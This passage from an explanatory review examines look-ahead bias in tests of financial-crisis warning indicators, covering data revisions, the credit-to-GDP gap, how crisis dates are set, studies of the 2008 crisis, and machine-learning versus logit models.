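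Other projects use older text. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995. The narrow range also avoids what the model's developers call look-back bias, in which a model mixes up the meanings words had in different periods. In the early 1900s, for instance, "running a program" meant organising an event. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a larger model on text from before 1913 and used 2,344 historical events to check whether the cutoff held.

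Dated models are far smaller than the leading ones, so a fair test of a dated model is weak evidence of how well a leading model would forecast. Dated models can also retain some hindsight. Sarkar and Vafa note that if someone today selects old articles about companies that survived, the selection itself reveals information about the future. The same would be true of an archive chosen because it covered countries that later had crises.

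### When later data make forecasts worse

Training on data from after the forecast date does not always make a model look more accurate. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined models that learn from large collections of numerical series instead of text. They used five versions, each with a separate model for every year, trained on share returns up to the end of that year. They forecast returns on the US stock market and 13 others over horizons of one to twelve months. For each forecast, they compared the model trained through the previous year with models trained through the forecast year and each of the two years after it. Every model received the same past returns as input.

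With US training data, the properly dated model was more accurate than the later models in 18 of the 20 combinations of version and horizon for the US market. To check whether any change of model would make forecasts worse, Chen and colleagues also measured an ordinary update that added one more year of past data. That update reduced the average error by 0.7 percent of the error of a simple historical average. The next update, the first to include data from after the forecast date, increased it by 5.7 percent. When the training data covered companies worldwide, the later models did slightly better than the properly dated ones in the typical case.

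A little algebra shows how extra information can do harm. Let e be the error of the properly dated forecast and D the change that the later model makes to it. The new error is e − D, so the squared error falls by

e² − (e − D)² = 2eD − D²

This is positive only if D is in the right direction and less than twice as large as e. If the true return is 1.0 percent and the original forecast is 0.6 percent, a later model that forecasts 0.8 percent does better, but one that forecasts 1.5 percent does worse, even though it also moves in the right direction. In the US tests, the changes were large and only loosely related to the original errors.

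Chen and colleagues stress that a forecast from a model trained on later data is not a fair historical forecast, even when it performs badly. Their result differs from that of Yan and colleagues, probably because the two kinds of model learn different things. A numerical model learns general patterns in returns, and patterns from 2015 may fit 2010 poorly, whereas a language model can learn that Kodak's shares rose on a particular day. Tests of language models on past crises are more like the Kodak case, since the training text usually names the country, the month and the outcome.

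## Data, trends and crisis dates that are revised later

A test whose data stop at the right date can still use later information, because statisticians keep correcting economic figures for years after publishing them. A data vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date. An economist who downloads the figures for 1996 today gets the latest vintage, which includes corrections that an analyst in 1996 did not have. Berg and Pattillo's test on the Asian crises stopped its training data at the right month but used figures from a later vintage.

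### How much a figure can change

*Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* (Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) gives an example for one indicator in one country. In the table below, each row is the year a figure describes and each column is the year an analyst looked it up.

| Year described | 2011 vintage | 2012 vintage | 2013 vintage | 2014 vintage | 2015 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
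| 2010 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 2011 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 2012 | 4.5 | 0.2 | −2.3 | −7.2 | −6.9 |
| 2013 | | 0.0 | −1.8 | −3.3 | −4.2 |

The 4.5 for 2012 was a forecast made a year ahead, and forecasters cut it to 0.2 during 2012. The first official figure, −2.3, came out in 2013. Statisticians changed it to −7.2 a year later and then to −6.9. If a reading below −5 counts as a signal, an economist who tests the indicator on the 2015 vintage will record one in 2012, but nobody could have seen it before 2014. Revisions can also go up, as when the same country's figure for 2009 rose from a forecast of 4.3 to a final 10.6.

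### Currency-crisis models on early and final data

Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) published a larger test under the same title. They set the thresholds and weights on data from 15 emerging economies for 1991 to 2010, which included 33 currency crises, and then made predictions for 2011 to 2017, when there were nine. They made each prediction twice, once with figures as they stood in October 2018 and once with private forecasters' average forecasts from four quarters earlier. The crisis window was four quarters. The table shows some of the results for single indicators and for a logit regression that signals when the estimated probability of a crisis exceeds 25 percent.

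| | Pre-crisis quarters with a signal, final data | Pre-crisis quarters with a signal, early data | Calm quarters with a signal, final data | Calm quarters with a signal, early data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export growth | 95% | 79% | 49% | 51% |
| Change in imports relative to reserves | 87% | 69% | 30% | 26% |
| Change in government budget balance | 82% | 69% | 31% | 37% |
| Change in reserves | 100% | 100% | 83% | 77% |
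| Logit regression | 77% | 66% | 10% | 9% |

Eight of the nine indicators had a worse noise-to-signal ratio on the early data than on the revised data. The exception, the change in reserves, was of little use because it gave a signal in more than 75% of calm quarters on both sets of data. Sometimes the ratio was only slightly worse. For imports relative to reserves, the early data produced fewer good signals but also fewer false alarms, and the ratio rose only from 0.34 to 0.38.

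The logit regression gave a signal before seven of the nine crises on final data and before six on early data. The difference was Venezuela's crisis in 2013. The result was the same at thresholds of 15 and 20 percent.

Two features of the test probably bias it in opposite directions. A forecast made four quarters ahead is older than the data an official would have had, since the first figures for most of the intervening year would already be published. Forecasters' averages also smooth out extremes, which would explain why the early data gave better probabilities than the final data for countries that had no crisis and worse ones for countries that did. On this count the test exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by using early data. But two of the regression's inputs, the over- or undervaluation of the currency and the cyclical part of domestic credit, had no forecasts, so Boonman and colleagues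 used final data for them in both versions. The "early" version therefore kept some hindsight in overvaluation, the variable with the largest weight in the regression.

Other researchers have compared vintages directly. Boonman and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which Derrick Reagle and Dominick Salvatore estimated the same probit model of the 1997–98 Asian crisis, covering 54 emerging economies, on three versions of the World Bank's 1996 data. They used the data as first issued, as updated in 1999 and as updated in 2004, and the estimates changed significantly. Jeffery Gunther and Robert Moore found in 2003 that a warning model for banks in 1996 to 1998 did better on data from May 2000 than on the first releases.

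### The US leading index as first published

The best-known case is the official US index of leading indicators, the older index that did well in the 2001 recession. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, pointed out that earlier evaluations used the revised index, whether they fitted an equation to the whole sample or held back later years for testing. They instead used the index as forecasters had seen it each month, and re-estimated their equation at each date. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim's summary, the revised index helped to predict industrial production, but the index as first published did not.

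Some of the difference came from ordinary corrections to the component series, and the rest came from changes to the list of components. When government statisticians dropped a series that had missed a recession and added one that had caught it, they recalculated the index for past years too. The revised index for 1973 therefore contains series that statisticians chose partly because of what happened in 1973 and afterwards. A later user of the data may never notice this specification search, because it took place before the data reached them.

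The finding did not hold for every period. *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) found that the index did predict industrial production one to six months ahead from 1989 to 2009 in a true real-time test. It also warns that a common shortcut, using the index as first published alongside final figures for past industrial production, hides the index's predictive power. The final figures are probably better predictors than the ones forecasters had, so they leave less for the index to add. Look-ahead bias can therefore make an indicator look worse if it affects the benchmark instead of the indicator.

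### Quasi-real-time data

True real-time tests are rare because few countries keep old vintages of their data. Most researchers use quasi-real-time data instead, which means they take the latest vintage but use each figure only from the date when statisticians would normally have published its first version. If national income comes out three months late, the test for June uses the figure for March.

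Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, used this method to test warning indicators for 18 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. The version published in 2011 changed "real time" in the title to "quasi real time". In it, they warn that indicators of the real economy might do worse in a true real-time test, because statisticians often revise them heavily. Holopainen and Sarlin's stricter test of banking-crisis models also used quasi-real-time data.

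A quasi-real-time test does not account for later revisions, as the first table shows. The 2012 figure available to an analyst in 2013 was −2.3. A quasi-real-time test run in 2015 correctly uses the 2012 figure only from 2013 on, but it uses the revised value of −6.9. The method works well for exchange rates, interest rates and share prices, which nobody revises, and less well for output or government budgets. It can therefore bias a comparison between indicators toward the ones with the heaviest revisions.

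### The credit-to-GDP gap and its trend

An indicator can also be revised heavily when the underlying data barely change. The clearest example is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is used to warn of banking crises. The credit-to-GDP ratio is what households and businesses owe, divided by a year's national income. This ratio tends to rise over decades as a country's financial system develops, so its level alone is hard to interpret. The gap is the ratio minus its long-run trend, in percentage points.

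Bank regulators adopted the gap after the 2008 crisis as a guide to the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must build up during credit booms so that they can absorb losses later. Under the rule of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, the buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 points and reaches its maximum of 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets at 10 points. In between,

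buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

so a gap of 6 points suggests a buffer of 1.25 percent.

To find the trend, economists use the Hodrick-Prescott filter. If cₜ is the ratio in quarter t, the filter picks the trend values μₜ that minimise

Σ(cₜ − μₜ)² + λ Σ[(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ) − (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum penalises a trend that departs from the data, and the second penalises a trend whose slope keeps changing. λ sets the balance between them, and a very large λ gives a straight line. Economists usually set λ to 1,600 for quarterly data. Basel uses 400,000 because it assumes that credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles, and λ scales with the fourth power of cycle length (4⁴ × 1,600 ≈ 400,000).

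The trend near the end of a series is unreliable because later data are needed to distinguish a new trend from a temporary bulge. A straight-line trend, the limiting case, makes this easy to calculate. Suppose a country's ratio was 100 for four years and rose to 110 in the fifth. The best-fitting line reaches 106 in year five, so the gap is 4 points and the buffer is about 0.6 percent. Four more years of data change the gap for year five, even if no figures are revised. If the ratio kept rising by 10 points a year to 150, the line fitted to all nine years passes through 116.7 in year five, and the gap for that year becomes −6.7 points. If the ratio instead fell straight back to 100 and stayed there, the gap for year five becomes 8.9 points, and the buffer should have been 2.2 percent.

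Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, measured how much the gap is revised in the United States. They collected 63 vintages of the ratio, from 1995 to 2010, and calculated the gap in three ways. The true real-time gap for each quarter used that quarter's vintage. The quasi-real-time gap used the 2010 vintage only up to that quarter, and the final gap used the whole 2010 vintage, including later years. The first two gave similar results, so most of the revision came from changes in the trend as later years were added, rather than from corrections to the data.

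Edge and Meisenzahl then compared the quasi-real-time and final gaps from 1980 to 2010. For most of the filters they tried, revisions were about as large as the gap itself. With the Basel filter, revisions were somewhat smaller, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points against 6.4 for the final gap. The two versions had a correlation of 0.73 and opposite signs in 27 percent of quarters. Only 40 percent of the quarters in the top tenth of the quasi-real-time gap were also in the top tenth of the final gap, but 91 percent of the quarters in the final top tenth had also been there in quasi-real time. A regulator using the quasi-real-time gap would therefore have missed few of the credit booms that the final gap identified, but would also have acted on many booms that the final gap did not identify.

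Such errors could have cut bank lending in the last quarter of 2001, when the US economy was at the bottom of a recession. Several filters produced a credit-to-GDP gap high enough to require a capital buffer, and Edge and Meisenzahl estimate that a 2 percent buffer would have reduced lending by between $45 billion and $141 billion.

### Whether the one-sided gap still works

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, defended the gap. In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, its economists Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) replied that the final gap is the wrong standard because no official can use it. A two-sided trend draws on the whole series. Officials use a one-sided trend, which they recalculate every quarter from the data up to that quarter. Kauko and Tölö (2020) note that both the Basel Committee and the European Systemic Risk Board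 recommend the one-sided trend to national regulators.

The BIS (2014) reply also compares how well the two gaps predicted banking crises in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012. The two-sided gap predicted better only at horizons of less than four quarters. At longer horizons, which are the ones officials need for a warning, the one-sided gap did much better, even though the two-sided gap uses later data.

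The straight-line example suggests why. Suppose the boom that took credit to 150 ended in a banking crisis in year nine. The one-sided gap was positive in year five, four years before the crisis, but the two-sided gap for that year was negative because the two-sided trend had absorbed much of the boom. The US "errors" of the early 2000s may be similar. Edge and Meisenzahl count a high reading in the second quarter of 2003 as a false alarm because the final gap was not extreme, but the American banking crisis began a little over four years later. Credit grew so fast in between that it pulled up the final trend for 2003.

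Edge and Meisenzahl judged the gap by how accurately it measures excess credit, while the BIS judged it by whether it warns of crises. An indicator can measure excess credit poorly and still give useful warnings. *Mind the Basel Gap* (Lof and Jylhä, 2019) helps explain why by showing that the one-sided gap is nearly the same as the change in the credit-to-GDP ratio over the previous 16 quarters. Readers can therefore treat the gap as a measure of how fast debt has grown over four years and lose little by ignoring the trend. Fast debt growth can precede crises even when nobody can say what the right level of debt was.

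The reply is convincing on the trend, but the BIS test still involves some hindsight. Its gaps are quasi-real-time because they use current figures for past credit. This probably matters little in the United States, where Edge and Meisenzahl found the data revisions small, and researchers in Norway and South Africa have reported the same. It could matter more where statisticians changed their methods, as in Japan, where the series jumped by about 10 percentage points in 1998 as a result. A BIS simulation suggests that such a jump affects the gap for more than 20 years. The gap also depends on when the series starts. When the BIS economists dropped the first five years of data from actual series, the gap could take 20 years to return to what it had been, although its ability to predict crises did not change. They advise against using the gap with less than ten years of data.

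The choice of λ is another possible source of hindsight. *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) found that a value of 400,000 gave the best forecasts in the crises it examined. But Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe had already proposed that value in 2002, so the crises of 2007 and 2008 could not have influenced the choice.

The BIS reply also doesn't resolve how to measure the gap in past periods. Quast (2022) shows with data for 43 countries that the Basel gap does not settle on a final value as more data come in. Each new quarter of data changes the estimated trend for earlier quarters, so an official who compares today's gap with the gap in an earlier boom may be using two different trends. She finds that this leads to capital buffers of the wrong size.

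Alternatives to the Basel gap can bring look-ahead bias back. One replaces the filter with a regression that forecasts the credit ratio five years ahead from its past values and treats the forecast error as the gap. According to *Measuring the Credit Gap*, this version does slightly better than the Basel gap when a researcher estimates the regression on each country's full series, which includes data that an official in 1980 could not have had. If the researcher used only past data, the earliest forecasts would be very poor because they would rely on 18 overlapping quarters to estimate five coefficients.

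### Currency-crisis dates

Researchers also revise lists of past crises. The signals approach dates a currency crisis to any month when its pressure index is more than three standard deviations above its average. The average and standard deviation are calculated from the whole series, so a later crisis can remove an earlier one from the list. The country in the first section had an index with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3. Its crisis line is therefore 9.5, and a reading of 10.5 in 1982 counts as a crisis. Suppose these figures are based on 300 months of data, and then the currency collapses and the index reaches 32 in a single month. The standard deviation rises to 3.5 and the crisis line to about 11.1. The 1982 reading no longer counts as a crisis, so an indicator that gave a signal in 1981 now has a false alarm instead of a success.

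When Berg and Pattillo re-ran the study by Kaminsky and her colleagues, they could not match 14 of its 76 crisis dates. With a 24-month window before each crisis, up to 336 months may belong in a different cell of the four-cell table. Some of the gap between the original results and the re-run may therefore come from the crisis dates rather than the indicators.

Crisis dates also depend on which variables go into the index. The version most common for emerging economies leaves out interest rates, because governments often controlled them or there were no usable data. An index made of exchange rates and reserves may therefore miss attacks like those on Argentina in 1995 and Hong Kong in 1997, which both defended their currencies by raising interest rates sharply. Boonman and colleagues used dates that combine several numerical rules with narrative accounts and expert opinion. Eight of their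 nine crises after 2010 met both of their main numerical criteria, but Brazil's in 2015 met only the one for large depreciations. The logit regression missed Brazil's crisis on both final and early data, so requiring both criteria would have raised the regression's record on final data from seven out of nine to seven out of eight.

### Banking-crisis dates

Banking crises have no equivalent of the pressure index. Most lists date them from events such as bank closures, nationalisations, large rescues and emergency guarantees, most of which are government actions. In 2009 John Boyd, Gianni De Nicolò and Elena Loukoianova argued that the standard lists therefore record the government's response to a crisis rather than its start. They used sharp falls in bank lending and deposits to build a separate measure of trouble, and found that it predicted the dates in four widely used lists.

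Late crisis dates make indicators look better than they are. Suppose that banks take heavy losses in the spring of one year, their share prices collapse that summer, and the government rescues them the following spring. A list based on the rescue dates the crisis about nine months after the collapse in share prices, so the collapse counts as an early warning even though the banks were already in trouble. Boyd and his co-authors also found that the factors that made a shock to the banks more likely differed from those that made a government response more likely. A model fitted to the standard lists may therefore partly be forecasting which governments step in.

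In 2021, Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong proposed dating banking crises by falls in bank share prices. They collected returns on bank shares in 46 countries from 1870 to 2016 and looked for falls of 30 percent or more, which they checked against historical accounts. Large falls tended to come before panics by depositors and other creditors, and were followed by weak lending and output even when there was no panic. The method found several crises missing from earlier lists. These omissions are a form of selection on the outcome, since historians are more likely to remember episodes that ended in a panic or a rescue.

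Share prices have the advantage that they are not revised, but they are less suitable as the only criterion for a crisis. Bank shares can also fall by 30 percent in a general stock market crash that leaves the banks solvent, which is why Baron and his co-authors needed the historical accounts. Their crisis dates also make it harder to test share prices as a warning indicator, because the same series would help determine both when the signal came and when the crisis began.

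### Recovery years counted as calm

The usual methods label every month either pre-crisis or calm. The years just after a crisis are labelled calm, even though output may be falling, reserves may be low and banks may have stopped lending. In 2006, Matthieu Bussière and Marcel Fratzscher called the resulting distortion "post-crisis bias".

Suppose an indicator signals whenever reserves fall quickly. It signals in 40 of 100 pre-crisis quarters, 80 of 800 ordinary quarters and 50 of 100 recovery quarters. Without the recovery quarters, its noise-to-signal ratio is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. Counting them as calm gives 130 false alarms in 900 quarters and raises the ratio to 0.36. The indicator looks worse because it also responds to the damage a crisis leaves behind.

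The bias can also make an indicator look better than it is. Credit usually grows slowly after a crisis, so an indicator that signals when credit booms almost never does so in recovery years. If it gave the same signals as the first indicator in the other quarters but only two in the recovery, counting the recovery as calm would lower its ratio from 0.25 to about 0.23. That improvement would come from quarters when a credit boom was hardly possible.

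Bussière and Fratzscher replaced the two groups with three: calm, pre-crisis and recovery. They used a multinomial logit, which extends the ordinary logit to more than two outcomes. It calculates one weighted sum of the indicators for the pre-crisis state, z₁, and another for recovery, z₂, each with its own weights:

P(pre-crisis) = e^z₁ ÷ (1 + e^z₁ + e^z₂)

P(recovery) = e^z₂ ÷ (1 + e^z₁ + e^z₂)

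The remaining probability belongs to the calm state. Because each state has its own weights, falling reserves can point to a coming crisis in one equation and to the aftermath of the last one in the other. In their tests on emerging economies from 1993 to 2001, this model predicted crises substantially better than the model with two groups.

A simpler remedy is to leave out the recovery years, as some researchers do. Boonman and colleagues drop the quarters of the crisis itself but keep those that follow. Dropping the later quarters too could exclude a second crisis that begins while a country is recovering from the first. Argentina, for example, had crises at the start of 2014 and the end of 2015.

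Both remedies require someone to decide when a recovery ended, which is much easier years later. An official in Buenos Aires in early 2015 could not tell whether the economy was still recovering or already approaching the next crisis.

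## Banking-crisis indicators before and after 2008

Before 2008, economists had linked banking crises to two different sets of warning signs. In 1998, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache fitted a logit regression to crises in rich and poor countries from 1980 to 1994, and found crises more likely when growth was low and when inflation and real interest rates were high. In 2002, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the BIS showed that rapid growth in credit and asset prices predicted banking crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999, as Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) recount in *Predictable Financial Crises*. In 2006, credit and house prices gave officials in Washington and Madrid much more reason to worry than growth and inflation did.

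The 2008 crisis was a good test of the usual warning indicators because it reached almost every rich country, and many poorer ones, within a few months. Some countries suffered far more than others, so economists could check whether the indicators had identified the worst cases.

### A search through 65 causes

Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, asked whether conditions in 2006 or earlier accounted for which countries suffered most. Because they already knew that a crisis had come in 2008, their task was easier than forecasting, which also requires getting the date right.

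Their sample was the 107 countries that in 2003 had either an income per person of at least $10,000, or an income per person of at least $4,000 and a population of at least a million. It included many countries that came through the crisis well, so they did not select on the outcome. They measured the damage by changes, mostly over 2008, in national income, share prices, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating. Iceland did worst. Its share prices fell by 90 percent, the price of foreign currency rose by 90 percent, and its credit rating dropped by 32.5 points on a 100-point scale.

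No single one of these measures captures the severity of a crisis, so Rose and Spiegel treated severity as a hidden quantity and estimated two sets of equations together:

yᵢⱼ = βⱼξᵢ + υᵢⱼ

ξᵢ = γxᵢ + ζᵢ

Here ξᵢ is the hidden severity of the crisis in country i, yᵢⱼ is the country's result on damage measure j, xᵢ is a possible cause, and υ and ζ are errors. ξ is scaled to match the change in share prices, so a lower value means a worse crisis. A possible cause gets a large coefficient γ only if it helps explain what the four damage measures have in common.

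In *Predicting Crises, Part II*, a short summary of their work, Rose and Spiegel (2009) report testing 65 candidate causes, including bank regulation, credit, house and share prices, foreign debt, reserves, budgets, political institutions and latitude. They added each one to the model separately, controlling for a country's population and income. They then repeated the tests with another credit rating, without the exchange rate, with a different estimation method, and with regional groupings in place of population and income.

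Only one economic cause held up across all these versions. Countries whose stock markets had grown most relative to national income from 2003 to 2006 suffered more, with a coefficient of −10.2 and a standard error of 2.0. The coefficient for the rise in house prices over the same years was −3.0, with a standard error of 5.4, so the effect could easily have been zero. Measures of bank regulation did no better. A few other causes passed in some versions, but about three of the 65 candidates would pass a 5 percent test by luck. Rose and Spiegel also describe countries with few reserves relative to their short-term debt as more vulnerable, but their main estimate has the opposite sign, which flips when they leave out the exchange rate.

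The stock-market result is less useful than it looks because the fall in share prices is one of the four measures of damage, and prices that have risen a long way have further to fall. When Rose and Spiegel instead used an ordinary regression on a combined damage score, stock-market growth was no longer significant.

They suggested three possible reasons for the failure. The causes may have differed between countries, a worldwide shock may have caused damage regardless of national conditions, or the trouble may have spread from the United States through trade and lending, which their model left out. Poor measurement may also have contributed, since they collected their data in early 2009. Japan's economy shrank sharply that winter, but the model rated Japan as lightly damaged because the yen had risen.

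Rose and Spiegel (2011), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, extended the period to 2009 and concentrated on causes that other researchers had found to work, but they still found few reliable indicators. Richer countries again suffered more, and countries with current account surpluses seemed better protected. In a VoxEU column, they applied the model that best fitted 2008–09 to the global downturns of 1991 and 2001 as an out-of-sample test. Loose credit market regulation was the most robust predictor of a severe downturn in 2008–09, but it was often associated with a milder one in 1991 and 2001.

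The column also gives examples that don't fit the usual story. Credit had grown fast before 2008 in Australia, Canada and South Africa, which did fairly well, while house prices had fallen in Japan, Germany and Portugal, which did not do well.

### Letting older studies choose the indicators

Frankel and Saravelos (2010), in *Are Leading Indicators of Financial Crises Useful for Assessing Country Vulnerability?*, thought selection bias was perhaps the most important problem with this kind of research, because economists choose their indicators after seeing the crises. They therefore based their own choice on older studies, counting how many of 83 papers, most of them about currency crises, had found each type of indicator statistically significant. Reserves were significant in 50 papers, the real exchange rate in 48, national income in 25, and credit and the current account in 22 each.

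This method is rough because some indicators score low only for lack of testing, and the reviews that Frankel and Saravelos combined used different standards for significance. Seven of the papers were recent enough that some dealt with the 2008 crisis itself. Without those seven, reserves and the real exchange rate tie at 45 papers each, still about twice the count for any other indicator.

They then tested the old indicators on 2008–09, using data from 2007 or earlier. Their measures of damage included falls in the currency, share prices, industrial production and national income, and whether the country had to borrow from the IMF. They tried five measures of reserves against five kinds of damage, and 13 of the 25 results were significant at the 5 percent level. Countries with more reserves generally suffered less.

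Overvaluation was a weaker indicator. Currencies that had become expensive before the crisis were more likely to fall during it, but overvaluation had no clear link with lost output. In older studies, slowing growth had been a warning sign, but in 2008–09 the countries that had grown fastest tended to lose more output. Frankel and Saravelos concluded that growth should no longer count as a warning indicator.

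Even the indicators that worked were weak. Reserves worth a year's national income, which very few countries hold, were associated with a crisis only one standard deviation milder. A probit model based on reserves and income correctly flagged about three in ten of the countries that turned to the IMF and wrongly flagged about two in ten of those that didn't. Its noise-to-signal ratio was about 0.67, slightly worse than the 0.61 that Berg and Pattillo found for the signals approach in 1997.

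### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is probably because the studies measured damage over different periods. Rose and Spiegel's first study measured it mostly over the calendar year 2008, but the worst of the crisis ran from the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 to about March 2009. Frankel and Saravelos measured currencies and share prices over those months, and output from mid-2008 to mid-2009.

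Suppose one currency is worth 100 in January 2008, rises to 115 by September, and falls to 92 by December and 80 by March. Another stays at 100 until September, then falls to 90 by December and 88 by March. Over the calendar year, the first loses 8 percent and the second 10 percent, so the second country looks worse off. From September to March, however, the first loses 30 percent and the second only 12 percent. An indicator that correctly identified the first currency as more vulnerable would fail a test based on the calendar-year figures. Rose and Spiegel's update added 2009 but still used annual data.

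Rose and Spiegel also looked for a single underlying severity of damage, while Frankel and Saravelos examined each kind of damage separately. Currency falls were almost uncorrelated with falls in share prices (0.04) and only weakly correlated with falls in national income (0.17). Part of the reason is that some countries, such as Latvia and Lithuania, kept their currencies tied to the euro through a severe recession. If reserves protect a currency more than they protect output, a single severity score can hide the effect.

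The samples differed too. Rose and Spiegel left out the poorest countries, where a shortage of foreign money probably matters most. Frankel and Saravelos had exchange-rate data for 156 countries but industrial production data for only 58. They also used a more lenient standard of proof, calling an indicator useful if it was significant for at least two of the five kinds of damage and pointed in a consistent direction. Rose and Spiegel wanted results that held up under almost every change to the model.

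Frankel and Saravelos's study is the better test of whether reserves matter, because the indicator came from older crises. It still was not a forecast, because they used 2008–09 data to estimate the size of each effect and chose the crisis's start and end dates after seeing when markets collapsed and recovered. Both studies also covered only one crisis and could not show whether an indicator signals at the right time.

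### Credit booms and asset prices

Studies of credit booms pool many crises and follow each country over time, so they can test timing. Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor's 2012 study used records for 14 rich countries going back to 1870. According to Greenwood and colleagues, it found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a year's credit growth raised the probability of a crisis in the next five years by 2.8 percentage points. This estimate is in-sample, and it is small. When Greenwood and colleagues repeated the exercise on more recent data, credit growth accounted for only about 2.5 percent of the variation in whether a crisis came within three years.

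Greenwood and colleagues got much stronger results by combining credit with asset prices, as Borio and Lowe had done. They used data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and the crisis dates that Baron, Verner and Xiong had built partly from bank share prices. A country is in the "red zone" for businesses if, over the previous three years, business debt has risen by more than about 9 percent of national income (the top fifth of all cases) and share prices have risen by more than about 30 percent after inflation (the top third). The red zone for households uses household debt and house prices in the same way.

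| Previous three years | Crisis within one year | Crisis within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Business debt and share prices both in the red zone | 13% | 45% |
| Business debt in top fifth, share prices in middle third | 12% | 19% |
| Business debt and share prices both in the middle | 5% | 8% |
| Household debt and house prices both in the red zone | 14% | 37% |
| Household debt in top fifth, house prices in middle third | 2% | 13% |
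| Household debt and house prices both in the middle | 3% | 3% |

A crisis was much more likely to follow a fast rise in debt when prices were also booming, but it could take years to arrive. The United States entered the household red zone in 2002 and stayed there until 2006, and the crisis began in 2007. An official who acted on the signal in 2002 would have had to defend the decision for five years.

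The 45 percent comes from about 75 country-years, 34 of which preceded a crisis, but they are not independent tests. Sweden was in the business red zone in 1987, 1988 and 1989 and had a banking crisis in 1991, so with a three-year window its single boom counts as one false alarm and two successes. Many of the other country-years come from one worldwide boom in the mid-2000s.

The cutoffs for the red zone come from the whole period, so the headline figures are in-sample and contain some look-ahead bias. Greenwood and colleagues report similar results when they calculate the cutoffs only from earlier years, when they stop the analysis before 2008, and when they use older lists of crises, which do not depend on bank share prices. These checks make it hard to dismiss the result as a product of 2008 or of one list of dates. The result is still not a real forecast, because the researchers knew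 about 2008 when they chose the three-year window and the combination of variables. Borio and Lowe published the general idea five years before the American crisis.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that booms in other countries matter. Germany was far from the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. Once the model accounted for those countries, Germany's estimated probability of a crisis within three years was 37 percent, and it had one in 2008. Rose and Spiegel had suggested that their purely national causes might have failed because the trouble came from abroad, and Germany fits that explanation.

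The credit-to-GDP gap also dates from before the crises of 2007 and 2008. But most published scores for it, including those in the BIS comparison across 26 countries, mix those crises with older ones, so the scores are not purely out-of-sample. The evidence is cleaner for models that combine the gap with other indicators, because some researchers re-estimated these models quarter by quarter through the crisis.

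### Machine learning against a simple regression

Holopainen and Sarlin found that newer machine-learning methods beat conventional ones even when they trained each model only on earlier quarters. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018) ran a similar comparison in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* and found the opposite.

The study covered 22 banking crises in 15 rich countries between 1970 and 2016, and tested how well different methods predicted whether a crisis would start five to twelve quarters later. Each method used the same ten indicators, including the credit gap, house prices, share prices, investment and the current account. The study compared a logit regression with four machine-learning methods: a random forest, a decision tree, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. The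 nearest-neighbours method looks up the most similar past quarters, and a support vector machine draws a boundary between pre-crisis and calm quarters.

Each score below is 1 minus the share of pre-crisis quarters without a warning, minus the share of calm quarters with a false alarm. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always or never warns scores 0. For the out-of-sample scores, Beutel and colleagues re-estimated the models every quarter from mid-2005 to the end of 2016, leaving out recent quarters whose outcome a forecaster could not yet have known.

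| Method | In-sample score | Out-of-sample score |
|---|---|---|
| Logit regression | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 |

The machine-learning methods fitted the old crises almost perfectly but were close to useless, or worse, on the new ones, which is a sign of overfitting. Beutel and colleagues add that a near-perfect score should itself arouse suspicion. Suppose the true probability of a crisis were 80 percent in half of all quarters and 20 percent in the other half. A forecaster who knew these probabilities exactly and warned whenever they exceeded 50 percent would still miss a fifth of the pre-crisis quarters and give false alarms in a fifth of the calm ones, for a score of 0.60. A model that scores 0.99 on past data has therefore almost certainly fitted chance patterns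 in that data.

The logit regression would have given warnings before the 2007–08 crisis in many countries. A version estimated once on data up to mid-2005 did about as well as the one that Beutel and colleagues updated every quarter, so the result didn't depend on updating the model as the crisis unfolded. The weight on the credit gap also changed little over the period. A rise of one standard deviation in the gap added about 3.8 percentage points to the probability of being in a pre-crisis quarter, which averaged about 9.5 percent. A fall of one standard deviation in the current account added 4.5 points.

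The choice of indicators mattered as much as the choice of method. With only growth, investment, inflation and interest rates, every method scored below zero out of sample, meaning an official would have done better to ignore their warnings. These indicators are close to the conditions that Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache emphasised in 1998. The logit scored 0.37 with only credit and asset prices, and 0.44 with only the current account, the exchange rate and oil prices.

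Holopainen and Sarlin may have reached a different answer because their data started later. More than 95 percent of their pre-crisis quarters fell in the period they were forecasting, so their first models had very few examples to learn from, and a few quarters could determine which method performed best. Beutel and colleagues had nearly 60 percent of their pre-crisis quarters available for the first forecast. Other studies that favored random forests evaluated them by cross-validation, where information leaks between neighboring quarters and makes flexible methods look more accurate than they are.

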